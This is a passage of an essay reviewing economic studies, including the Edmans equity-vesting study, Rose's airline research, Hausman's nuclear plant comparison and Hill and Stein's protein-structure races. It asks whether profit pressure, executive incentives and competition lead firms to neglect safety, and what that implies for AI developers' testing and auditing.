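Take an invented company with lasting earnings of $10 million a year, which investors value at ten times that amount. By postponing maintenance, its manager can add $1 million to this year's earnings at a cost of $3 million later. The company is really worth $100 million if the manager does the maintenance and $98 million if not. Investors see only the reported earnings, so the price depends on what they expect the manager to do:

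| | Price if the manager does the maintenance | Price if the manager postpones it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect maintenance | $100 million | $110 million |
| Investors expect postponement | $88 million | $98 million |

Postponing maintenance raises the company's price today by $10 million, whatever investors expect. Investors therefore expect the manager to postpone it, and the company ends up worth $98 million. Nobody is fooled, but the company has lost $2 million. A manager who did the maintenance anyway would be worse off, because investors would take the lower earnings as a sign of a weaker business.

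With these numbers, the manager weighing today's share price against the company's true value postpones maintenance if the share price gets more than a sixth of the total weight. A manager who will sell shares soon could easily give it more than that.

Managers can neglect the long term even without competitors, because investors can see earnings but not what the manager gave up to produce them. Investors also find it hard to see how carefully an AI company tests its models, so its managers should face the same temptation. Letting outsiders verify safety spending might reduce that temptation even if competition stayed as intense.

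### When executives are about to sell shares

In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2016), Edmans, Fang and Lewellen tested whether chief executives invest less when they care more about the current share price. Companies often pay executives in shares and options that they can't sell or use until they "vest" on a set date. Chief executives tend to sell more shares in quarters when more of their equity vests.

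Companies usually set vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on whether the company has good projects in a given quarter. That makes them a much better test than actual share sales, because a chief executive who knows the business is in trouble might both sell shares and cut investment without one causing the other.

The main analysis covers 26,724 quarterly observations of chief executives, using pay data for 2006 to 2010. When the amount of equity vesting was one standard deviation higher, annualised growth in spending on research and equipment was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets. That difference equals 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year for a typical company in the sample. Companies were also more likely to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts when more equity was vesting.

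Edmans and colleagues considered two other explanations. Boards might have timed the vesting dates to match an expected fall in investment opportunities, but the result held when the researchers counted only awards made at least two years earlier. The cuts might also have helped companies whose chief executives had been spending too much. They found no improvement in costs or sales growth, which makes a general efficiency drive unlikely, but they could see only how much companies invested, not whether the abandoned projects were worthwhile.

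This is good evidence that the timing of pay changes real decisions, though not by much. One likely reason the effect is small is that chief executives had an average of $5.7 million in equity still to vest, compared with $785,000 vesting in an average quarter, so serious damage to the company would have cost them more than they could gain.

### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

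Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied injuries instead of investment. They matched companies' earnings to injury records that the US workplace safety regulator collected from shops and factories. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which reprints the researchers' summary.

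Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. About one worker in 24 was injured at these firms, compared with about one in 27 at others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*.

Caskey and Ozel found higher injury rates at firms that just met or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. If poor finances alone explained the injuries, the firms that missed should have had the highest rates. The pattern fits the idea that managers close to a target push workers harder or cut safety spending to reach it. Caskey and Ozel found signs of both, in heavier workloads and unusually large cuts to discretionary spending.

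Other differences between the groups could explain the result, because nobody assigned firms to be close to their targets. The study may also understate the effect, since some firms probably cut safety and still missed their forecasts, which would raise the injury rate in one of the comparison groups.

Pressure from analysts isn't always bad for workers, though. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers in the industry belong to a union. Managers of these firms were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting earnings. Stein's argument may explain this, since analysts who ask about safety make it harder for managers to hide cuts in safety spending.

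### Too little money or too much temptation

A company may neglect safety because it can't afford precautions or because it can earn more by skipping them. The claim that large expected profits lead AI companies to neglect long-term risk is about the second reason. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found evidence for the first in 43,721 yearly records from US workplaces between 2002 and 2009.

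When a firm's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than average. At the average injury rate in the sample, that is about two extra injuries a year per 1,000 workers. The study compared different years at the same workplace, so permanent differences between workplaces can't explain the increase. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt didn't, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the debt.

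Debt might still have risen for reasons that also made work more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that suddenly changed how much cash some firms had:

- In 2004, a temporary US tax cut let firms bring home foreign profits cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due at the time.
- During the 2000s, changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less cash to spend on their other businesses.

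Comparisons of affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones broadly agreed, and implied that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower injuries by about 8% to 12%. The oil comparison is weaker evidence than the others because it included only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) is consistent with these results. It reports that workplaces became less safe after a firm broke the terms of a loan and its creditors gained more control.

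Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that higher prices can make work more dangerous, even though the evidence above, by itself, suggests that larger profits should make companies safer. Their paper, *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, first published in 2022, combined the world prices of 16 metal commodities with quarterly records from US mines between 1983 and 2015. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety equipment, but it also means the mine loses more revenue for every hour it spends on training or repairs.

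The second effect was stronger. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal led to 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker. If the same relationship held for much larger changes, doubling the price would raise this rate by about 11%. Inspectors also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price, including more violations that they blamed on negligence or deliberate acts by the employer.

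Charles and colleagues then looked at companies that owned several mines, to separate the effect of extra cash from the temptation created by higher prices. If the price of copper rises, a company's gold mine may receive some of the extra cash, but its gold is worth no more than before. Injuries fell at mines in this position.

The mining result is probably the best evidence from an established industry for the claim that large expected profits lead companies to neglect long-term risk. These mines sell at world prices they can't influence, so a mine doesn't gain by beating a particular rival. The extra injuries came from the chance to earn more by producing more now. However, these price changes were often temporary, which gave managers a reason to hurry that a lasting rise in profits might not give them.

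An AI developer may have expensive computing contracts to pay for and also stand to gain a lot by moving quickly. More money would help with safety only if it didn't also raise the reward for releasing models sooner. Google and Meta can fund safety work with cash from advertising, much as a gold mine that also produces copper can draw on its copper income, but a company that depends on selling its latest model has to fund safety from the same product it is under pressure to release.

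### Bank executives before 2008

Banks before the financial crisis are a closer comparison in one respect, because their executives earned a great deal from activities that later did enormous damage. Many commentators doubted that pay had encouraged the banks' risk-taking, since the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that failed in 2008, seemed to have lost their fortunes along with their firms.

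Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found in *The Wages of Failure* that between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns together received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman received about $1 billion. These sums were well above the value of the executives' holdings at the start of the period, so they made money overall even though the banks collapsed.

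Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied a larger group of banks and reached a different conclusion. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options, or a larger share in cash bonuses, did no worse in the crisis. The chief executives hadn't sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they suffered very large losses.

Both findings can be true. Suppose an executive starts with shares worth $100 million and takes out $20 million a year for seven years by running a risky bank. If the bank then fails and the shares become worthless, the executive has $140 million, a gain of $40 million. A careful strategy that paid $10 million a year and kept the shares safe would have left the executive with $170 million, so the gain doesn't prove that the risk paid off.

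But the gamble might have looked attractive beforehand. If the bank had survived, the executive would have had $240 million, so the risky strategy had the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of failure was below 70%. Without the extra $10 million a year, the executive would have had no reason to take any risk. Large losses at the end are weak evidence that pay was harmless, because executives keep the money they have already taken out.

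In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) examined whether mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of turning mortgages and other loans into tradable securities, expected house prices to crash. They looked at the managers' personal home purchases and sales, since anyone who expected a crash should have sold a home or avoided buying a bigger one. On average, the managers were no more cautious than lawyers or stock analysts outside the business, and some groups of managers were especially keen to buy.

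Many insiders apparently believed in the boom, which suggests that they misjudged the odds more than they gambled knowingly. Their pay may still have contributed to the mistake. People who were making money from mortgages may have found it easier to believe that house prices would keep rising, as Bénabou's theory of denial would predict, or optimists may have been more likely to choose the job. The managers also didn't run the banks. But if AI executives make the same kind of mistake, delaying their pay will do less good than better evidence about the danger.

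### Evidence against general short-termism

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics had for decades accused US companies of neglecting the long term. If the critics were right, profits should eventually have fallen, but US corporate profits were close to record levels.

This is a good reason to doubt that companies generally neglect their own future. It is much weaker evidence about whether they neglect harm to other people, which doesn't have to reduce profits.

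Investors who trade quickly don't necessarily make companies short-sighted. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that a good long-term project can raise the share price well before it pays off, so even someone who holds shares for a few weeks can profit. The argument is weaker if share prices move for reasons unrelated to the business, or if investors can't see the project.

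Investors in AI companies can be patient about profits. They paid a high price for Anthropic's shares although most of the profits they hoped for were years away. They may still demand fast growth, however. Aghion and Stein (2008) modelled companies that choose between growth and higher profit margins, depending partly on which the stock market rewards.

That difference affects which safety investments are most at risk. Investors who want growth may not mind if a company hires more safety researchers, which lowers its margin. But delaying a model for two months of testing slows the company's growth, so it could face pressure to shorten testing even while its safety budget is rising.

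### From salaried managers to founders

A founder who plans to keep nearly all their shares has less reason to improve one quarter's results. In the maintenance example, such a founder would put less than a sixth of the weight on today's price and would do the maintenance. Edmans and colleagues make a similar point about shares that a chief executive intends to hold for a long time. Founders with voting control also have less need to worry about losing their jobs, a major concern among the executives Graham and colleagues interviewed. Ordinary short-termism should therefore be weaker among founders, unless they are about to sell shares or raise more money.

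But owning a lot of shares gives a founder no extra reason to care about people outside the company. It can even encourage risk-taking, because the founder gains more if a gamble succeeds. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found some evidence that banks did worse in the 2008 financial crisis when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests. A salaried manager who mainly wants to keep a good job might refuse a gamble that a founder would accept.

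The injury studies may be more relevant to founders than the quarterly earnings studies. Companies bear some of the cost of injuries through lost work and higher wages, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that firm value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in the injury rate. If companies cut precautions that protect their own workers and probably their own value, they have even less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers. But an ordinary workplace injury doesn't threaten to destroy the company, and a founder who believed that a model could destroy theirs might be much more careful with it than a mine manager is with repairs.

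## Studies of competition and safety in established industries

The studies of executives mostly examined a firm's finances without considering its rivals. In industries where several firms compete, researchers can compare places or periods with more and less competition and count accidents, deaths or lenient inspections. These firms also have far more at stake than people in an experiment.

Competition rarely changes without other conditions changing too. A new competitor may reduce a firm's profit, and the lower profit may leave managers just short of a target they badly want to meet. More competition, lower profit and a target just out of reach could each make a firm less safe, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, if airlines that lose money have more accidents, this is evidence about the effect of competition only if competition caused the losses.

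### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978, the US government controlled airlines' routes and fares. It then ended these controls but kept its safety rules. Many people feared that airlines competing on price would skimp on maintenance and training.

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reviewed the evidence on airline safety after the US deregulated the industry in 1978. At large US airlines, the accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Flying had been getting safer for decades, so the fall alone is weak evidence about the effect of deregulation, but accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the earlier trend.

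Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, two economists whose work Rose reviewed, looked at what had set off each accident. If airlines had cut maintenance too far, equipment failure should have caused a larger share of accidents. Instead, the rate of accidents caused by equipment failure fell by 71%, more than the overall rate. Another study of 42 jet engines found that airlines were sending them to the workshop less often, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Judging safety by maintenance visits would therefore have suggested, probably wrongly, that the airlines had become careless.

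New airlines may be an exception. From 1979 to 1986, passengers on established airlines had a one in 11.8 million chance of dying on a flight, compared with one in 870,000 on 19 airlines that had entered the market since deregulation. But the figure for the new airlines comes from only three fatal accidents, and a study of 105 airlines found that new entrants had less than half the total accident rate of established airlines.

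Cheaper fares may also have saved lives by persuading people to fly instead of drive. One estimate was more than 1,650 lives a year. Rose thought this implausibly large, but even a fifth of that number would exceed passenger deaths on US airlines in any one of the previous ten years.

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, had more years of data and found a more worrying trend, with accidents per departure rising since 1978. Official accident counts include minor events, such as a baggage cart hitting a plane, so the total can rise while flying becomes less deadly.

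Deregulation is a crude test because it reached all the large US airlines at once, leaving no regulated group for comparison. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, instead tracked competition month by month from 1990 to 2014, using an index that adds up the squares of the airlines' market shares. The index is higher in more concentrated markets. Ten equal airlines give 0.1, and four give 0.25. Accidents tended to be fewer when concentration rose, which would mean that competition does some harm, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The index also doesn't measure how much business an airline could win by cutting corners on safety, which would be closer to competitive pressure as Dafoe defines it.

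### Airline profits and targets

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied profits rather than competition, using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She related each airline's accident rate to its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids counting losses caused by the accidents.

Rose found that when an airline's profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared more and less profitable years at the same airline, so it is unlikely to exist only because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety.

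The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines. Accidents were too rare to confirm this, so Rose also used reports of incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. From 1981 to 1986, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents at the smallest airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at mid-sized ones. Among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Large airlines may differ because they can borrow more easily in a bad year or because regulators watch them more closely. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, since a careful airline may report more of its problems.

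Lower profits could have made airlines less safe even though accident rates didn't jump after deregulation. If deregulation had cut every airline's margin by 7.6 points, accidents would have been about 8% more frequent than otherwise, on Rose's estimate. Without deregulation, the accident rate would then have fallen by 57% instead of the 54% it actually fell. Accident rates vary too much from year to year for anyone to detect such a small difference. Rose drew no conclusion for or against deregulation, because that would also require knowing how deregulation had affected profits.

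Peter Madsen found a different pattern at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal, according to his university, BYU. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded the goal, an accident was 7% less likely, so airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Madsen doubted that managers consciously sacrifice safety to meet a target, but argued that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it. Caskey and Ozel found a similar pattern in worker injuries at firms that just met their earnings forecasts.

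Rose and Madsen can both be right because an airline can be short of money and close to its profit goal at the same time. An airline that earned a 1% margin last year and is about to earn 1% again has little to spend on maintenance, and it could beat last year's result with a small saving. An airline whose margin jumps from 10% to 15% has more to spend on maintenance and doesn't need further savings to beat last year's result.

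The two findings conflict for an airline whose profits collapse. Rose's estimates suggest that it becomes less safe, while Madsen's suggest that it becomes safer, perhaps because no saving on maintenance could make up the shortfall. The finance executives whom Graham and colleagues surveyed didn't seem to think that way, since they were least willing to invest when their company was going to miss its forecast by a lot. Madsen argues that the findings disagree because earlier researchers looked for a straight-line relationship when the real one is curved. The link between profits and accidents is also uncertain. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence that profitability affects accidents, but none in tests that consider only those two variables.

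Rises in fuel prices offer another way to test whether financial pressure affects safety, because they increase every airline's costs at once without giving any rival an obvious lead. Stamolampros found that a 10% rise in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by an 8% to 9% rise in accidents. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules after fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers' decisions were part of the cause. However, the link with accidents was statistically significant only at a delay of exactly three months, so some of it could be due to chance.

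The more profitable airlines were generally safer, which is some evidence against the claim that large profits lead companies to neglect safety. But these studies, like Cohn and Wardlaw's on debt and injuries, are about firms that are short of money rather than firms pursuing large profits they have not yet earned.

### Nuclear plants that sell at market prices

From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. Utilities kept the rest and charged prices that regulators set largely to cover the utilities' costs. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how safety changed in the two groups. Any nationwide trend would have affected both, so this is a better test than comparing airlines before and after deregulation.

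The reactors that were sold had fewer fires and fewer unplanned power changes, which are a sign of malfunction. Regulators also took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Still, safety didn't get worse, even though other researchers found that output rose by about 10 percentage points after the sales, which gave more opportunity for something to go wrong.

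Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner profits from almost every hour of operation. If a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor sells each megawatt-hour for $40 and spends $10 to produce it, a shutdown costs the owner $720,000 a day in lost profit, plus any repairs. A utility that could recover its costs from customers had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

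The improvement in safety may be smaller than it first appeared. When Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research, the effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, there is no sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

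The prospect of profit seems to have affected reactors differently from the mines that Charles and colleagues studied, where higher metal prices led to more injuries. A likely reason is that a mine can produce more by hurrying and usually keeps working after an injury, while a reactor already runs close to full power and a malfunction shuts it down.

Selling at a market price is also a mild form of competition, because one plant doesn't win the whole market by restarting a day before another. The study therefore provides little evidence about races, although it does show that commercial pressure need not harm safety.

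This research provides even less evidence about catastrophes. An owner would want to prevent fires and shutdowns because they interrupt production, but a weakness that would matter only in a severe earthquake might never do so or appear in the records. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) acknowledged that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one. She added that her result probably depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that the owner of a plant near the end of its life might skip repairs because few future profits are left to protect.

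A serious accident at one nuclear plant would hurt the owners of all the others. In edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, Bier, who led a study of deregulation for the US nuclear regulator, called such an accident disastrous for the whole industry. In race models, sharing the harm makes each firm less careful. But shared harm also gives firms a reason to check on one another, and US nuclear operators fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to do this. AI developers have a similar reason to inspect each other's precautions, though they have more secrets to protect from rivals.

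### Inspectors who want repeat business

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. The government sets the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. A garage can still attract customers by passing cars that should fail, and then earn much more from repairing and servicing those cars.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the one before, and the effect continued up to about the sixth.

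Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test that mechanics can easily manipulate, while newer cars had a computer-based test that is harder to cheat. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the older cars, which makes it unlikely that areas with many garages simply have cleaner cars.

New garages, which had few customers and were at high risk of failing, were the most likely to become lenient when they faced competition. Competition had less effect on garages whose customers were unlikely to leave. Bennett and colleagues call this a race to the bottom led by entrants.

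Competition made firms in this market serve drivers better, as it normally does, but here better service meant more pollution for other people to breathe. Carmakers seem to respond to competition similarly. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, Chopra and his co-authors modelled carmakers' actual emissions after the Volkswagen scandal and found that fierce competition leads to more cheating.

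Bennett and colleagues also mention a study of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Companies pay for their own ratings, and ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. Similarly, if AI developers choose and pay the outside auditors meant to keep them careful, strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones. A government could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to developers.

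### Hospitals with fixed prices

England has tried hospital competition twice, with different rules on prices. In the 1990s, public bodies bought care for local patients from competing hospitals in the National Health Service. These buyers could bargain over the price but had very little information about quality. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper compared death rates after heart attacks across places and years and concluded that competition probably made care worse.

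In 2006 the government told family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. It also fixed the prices of almost all hospital treatment and gave patients more information about waiting times and quality. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, used records from about 160 hospitals to compare areas where hospitals had many potential rivals with areas where they had few.

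Areas with more potential competition had higher death rates before the reform and lower ones afterwards. Patients in those areas also had shorter stays, and their treatment cost no more.

Economic theory offers a reason for the reversal. If buyers can see prices but not quality, a hospital can win a contract by lowering its price and may cut quality to pay for the discount. If the government instead fixes the price above the cost of treating one more patient, every extra patient is profitable, and the hospital can attract more only by offering something better than its rivals.

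The reform changed prices, choice and information at about the same time, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered most. Heart attacks are emergencies, so few patients are likely to compare hospitals first. If competition did reduce deaths from heart attacks, it probably did so by making hospitals better run in general.

The US evidence, which Gaynor and colleagues review, is mixed. Most of it concerns heart-attack patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, which pays hospitals fixed prices. Kessler and McClellan found that these patients were more likely to die in areas where a few hospitals dominated, and a later study found this only for high-risk patients. But a study of the Los Angeles area found more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia where hospitals faced more competition, and another US study found no effect. Fixed prices may make competition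 more likely to improve care, but they don't guarantee that it will.

### Banks with less to lose

Competition can also make a firm less careful by reducing what it would lose in a disaster. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of earning a bank an extra $60 million or bankrupting it. If the business is worth $100 million, the gamble loses the owners $20 million on average. If new competitors reduce the value of the business to $40 million, the same gamble gains them $10 million on average. Depositors have little reason to object if the government insures their money.

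In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) studied large US banks while governments were loosening limits on competition. He used a high market value relative to the book value of a bank's assets as a sign that its charter was valuable. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, so the depositors who could lose money apparently considered them safer. But well-run banks may be both valuable and safe, so the comparison doesn't prove that valuable charters made banks more cautious.

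Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) pointed out in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that a bank's borrowers choose risks too. Competition between banks lowers the interest that borrowers pay, which can lead them to choose safer projects.

As an illustration, suppose a borrower needs $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one has a 95% chance of returning $130, and the risky one has a 50% chance of returning $150. If a project fails, the borrower pays nothing back. This is the borrower's average profit:

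| Interest on the loan | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $23.75 | $22.50 |
| 12% | $17.10 | $19.00 |

The borrower picks the safe project if the loan charges 5% interest but the risky one if it charges 12%. A bank with little competition can charge higher rates, but more of its loans may fail as a result. Competition could therefore make a bank safer even if it also made the bank less valuable.

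There are good arguments that competition makes banks more stable, and also that it makes them less stable. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found almost no relationship on average. The estimates depended partly on how researchers defined competition and stability. The two effects may cancel out, or one may dominate in some countries and the other elsewhere.

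Keeley's argument is easier to apply to AI companies than Boyd and De Nicolò's, because AI companies don't lend to customers who then choose how much risk to take. If rivals can take a developer's customers within months, its existing business is worth less compared with the prize it hopes to win, so a gamble looks more attractive. The average result across the banking studies gives some reason to doubt that this effect is always large. But most of these studies are about whether banks stay solvent, which is only indirectly related to the harm a company might do to strangers.

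### Customers, strangers and regulators

These mixed results may arise because competition improves safety when customers can tell how safe a product is and would suffer the harm themselves. When they can't tell, or the harm would fall on other people, competition may make firms less safe unless a regulator enforces a minimum standard.

Hospitals and garages fit this explanation well. Competition under fixed prices improved survival in English hospitals but led New York garages to pass more cars at inspection. Patients want to survive, while drivers want a certificate and can see immediately whether they got one. New York's strict testing rules weren't enough to prevent this, because garages could break them without much risk.

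Airlines are harder to explain. Passengers bear the harm, but they can't see how well an airline maintains its planes, and they barely punish it for a crash. In the research Rose reviewed, demand hardly fell after fatal accidents before deregulation. Afterwards, airlines lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic over the four months following an accident, though that estimate was uncertain. An airline's shares fell by about 1.5% in the two days after a crash, an average loss of $12 million in 1990 prices. By comparison, if a life is worth $10 million, a crash that kills 100 people does $1 billion of harm.

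If passengers put little pressure on airlines to be safe, safety rules may explain why competition did so little damage. In 1978 the government tightened the rules for commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes. Their rate of passenger deaths in 1979–85 was less than half the 1970–78 rate, even though the industry had become more competitive. Other things changed too, including the planes, so the rules may not explain the whole drop.

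The nuclear results suggest that a regulator can do more than set a minimum safety standard. The public bears most of the harm from a nuclear accident and can't inspect a reactor, yet safety didn't decline, probably because owners expect to lose money if the regulator closes an unsafe plant. A similar power over AI models would give AI companies a strong incentive to make them safe. At its annualised revenue of $81 billion, Anthropic would lose about $220 million a day if it had to stop all sales.

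The explanation works less well for banks. Insured depositors have little reason to check on their bank, and taxpayers may have to cover the losses, so competition should do harm unless regulation prevents it, but on average the studies find almost no effect. The explanation also cannot account for the US hospital studies that disagree with one another even though Medicare fixes the price. Five industries are too few to separate the effects of three conditions, and conditions that fit are easy to find once the results are known.

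The explanation suggests that competition affects AI safety differently depending on the kind of harm. Businesses that buy an AI agent can notice if it leaks their records, so competition may well make agents better at protecting data. Catastrophic risk looks more like vehicle emissions, because customers benefit from a faster release while strangers bear most of the danger. Minimum standards are also weaker for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, since most of the safety measures that Bengio and colleagues describe are voluntary.

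The table keeps competition, profit and targets apart. Boyd and De Nicolò are missing from it because their contribution is a model.

| Industry and study | What varied | Design | Measure | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, Rose (review) | Competition, through deregulation | Before and after 1978 | Accidents per flight | No clear break from the trend |
| Airlines, Stamolampros | Competition, through market concentration | Monthly data, 1990–2014 | Accidents and serious incidents | Possibly worse with more competition |
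| Airlines, Rose (35 airlines) | Profit | Airlines tracked over 30 years | Accidents and incidents | Worse with lower profit, mainly at smaller airlines |
| Airlines, Madsen | Distance from a profit goal | 133 airlines, 1990–2007 | Accidents and incidents | Worst close to the goal |
| Nuclear power, Hausman | Exposure to market prices | Reactors sold compared with reactors not sold | Malfunctions, fires, enforcement and radiation | Better |
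| Nuclear power, Lei and Tsai | Exposure to market prices | Reanalysis of such comparisons | Emergency shutdowns | Little or no effect |
| Vehicle inspection, Bennett and colleagues | Competition, through nearby garages | Comparison of local markets | Share of cars passed | Worse |
| English hospitals in the 1990s, Burgess and colleagues | Competition with negotiated prices | Comparison across places and years | Deaths after heart attacks | Worse |
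| English hospitals from 2006, Gaynor and colleagues | Competition with fixed prices | Before and after, by local concentration | Deaths in hospital | Better |
| US hospitals, several studies | Competition, mostly with fixed prices | Mostly comparisons of local markets | Deaths, mainly after heart attacks | Mixed, more often better |
| Banks, Keeley | Charter value, which competition reduces | Comparison of large banks | Capital and interest on uninsured deposits | Worse with lower charter value |
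| Banks, Zigraiova and Havranek | Competition, measured in several ways | Meta-analysis of 31 studies | Several measures of stability | Close to zero |

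## Studies of markets where the first or largest takes most

AI developers are more like scientists racing to publish a discovery than like airlines, hospitals or garages. The first team to publish gets more credit than a team that reports the same result later, whereas an airline, hospital or garage can't win most of its market by being a few weeks ahead of a rival. Some software markets resemble AI even more closely, because an early lead in users can grow into control of the whole market.

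### Racing to publish a protein's shape

Knowing the shape of a protein helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs. To find that shape, a team usually grows crystals of the protein, records how they scatter X-rays, and adjusts a model until it fits the data. Spending more time on the crystals or the model tends to make the result more accurate, but it also gives rivals more time to publish first.

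In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether this pressure lowers the quality of the work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where teams generally have to submit a structure before a journal will publish it. The archive has scores for how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits them, and how much of the model bends at implausible angles. It calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't inflate their own. Hill and Stein combined the scores into one quality index.

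The competition a team expects is harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a race only if a second team had already submitted the same structure when the first team's version came out, so they missed contests that were not close at the end. They also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how often its structure was likely to be cited. They based this on facts known before the work began, such as the protein's organism and how many papers had discussed it. Scientists know these facts too, so promising proteins should attract more rivals.

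Among 16,215 structures from ordinary research teams, a promising protein (at the 90th percentile of potential) had roughly a 10% chance of ending in a race, compared with about 6% for an unpromising one (at the 10th percentile). Teams finished the promising protein about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from X-ray data to submission, but its structure was 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the unpromising protein would have the better structure about 68% of the time.

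The quality gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to solve. Accounting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. The gap also doesn't arise mainly because careless scientists choose fashionable topics, since it was still about 0.5 standard deviations when Hill and Stein compared proteins studied by the same lead scientist.

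Structural genomics groups provide a better check. These publicly funded teams try to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they care less about being first. If promising proteins were just harder, these groups should do equally badly on them. The table, worked out from the paper's estimates, shows how a promising protein compares with an unpromising one:

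| | Ordinary teams | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

On this comparison, competition lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the average effect in the experiments by Huber and colleagues. The gap that remains in the structural genomics groups may mean that promising proteins are harder, or that these groups care somewhat about being first too. Structural genomics groups also tend to work on smaller and less-studied proteins than the other teams, and they finish over a year sooner on average, probably in part because they seldom write a paper.

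The structural genomics groups spent more time on promising proteins, which is some evidence against the claim that a bigger prize alone causes neglect. In Hill and Stein's model, too, scientists rush a valuable project only because it attracts rivals. However, nobody in these groups stood to make a fortune, so their behavior doesn't show what a company without rivals would do for a trillion dollars.

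One result fits less well with the idea that competition lowers quality. When Hill and Stein directly compared structures that ended in a race with structures that didn't, quality was almost the same, although the racing teams finished about five months sooner. They argue that recorded races are a poor measure of the competition scientists fear. They found a large fall in quality when they predicted competition from whether a protein was human, since more teams pursue human proteins. But this method works only if the structures of human proteins differ in quality for no other reason, which is hard to prove. The comparison with structural genomics groups is more convincing.

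### Telling scientists that they have a rival

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that randomly varied competition, though only in a hypothetical scenario. They asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish a project, telling some to assume a chance of more than 90% that another team was working on something very similar, and others to assume a chance of less than 10%.

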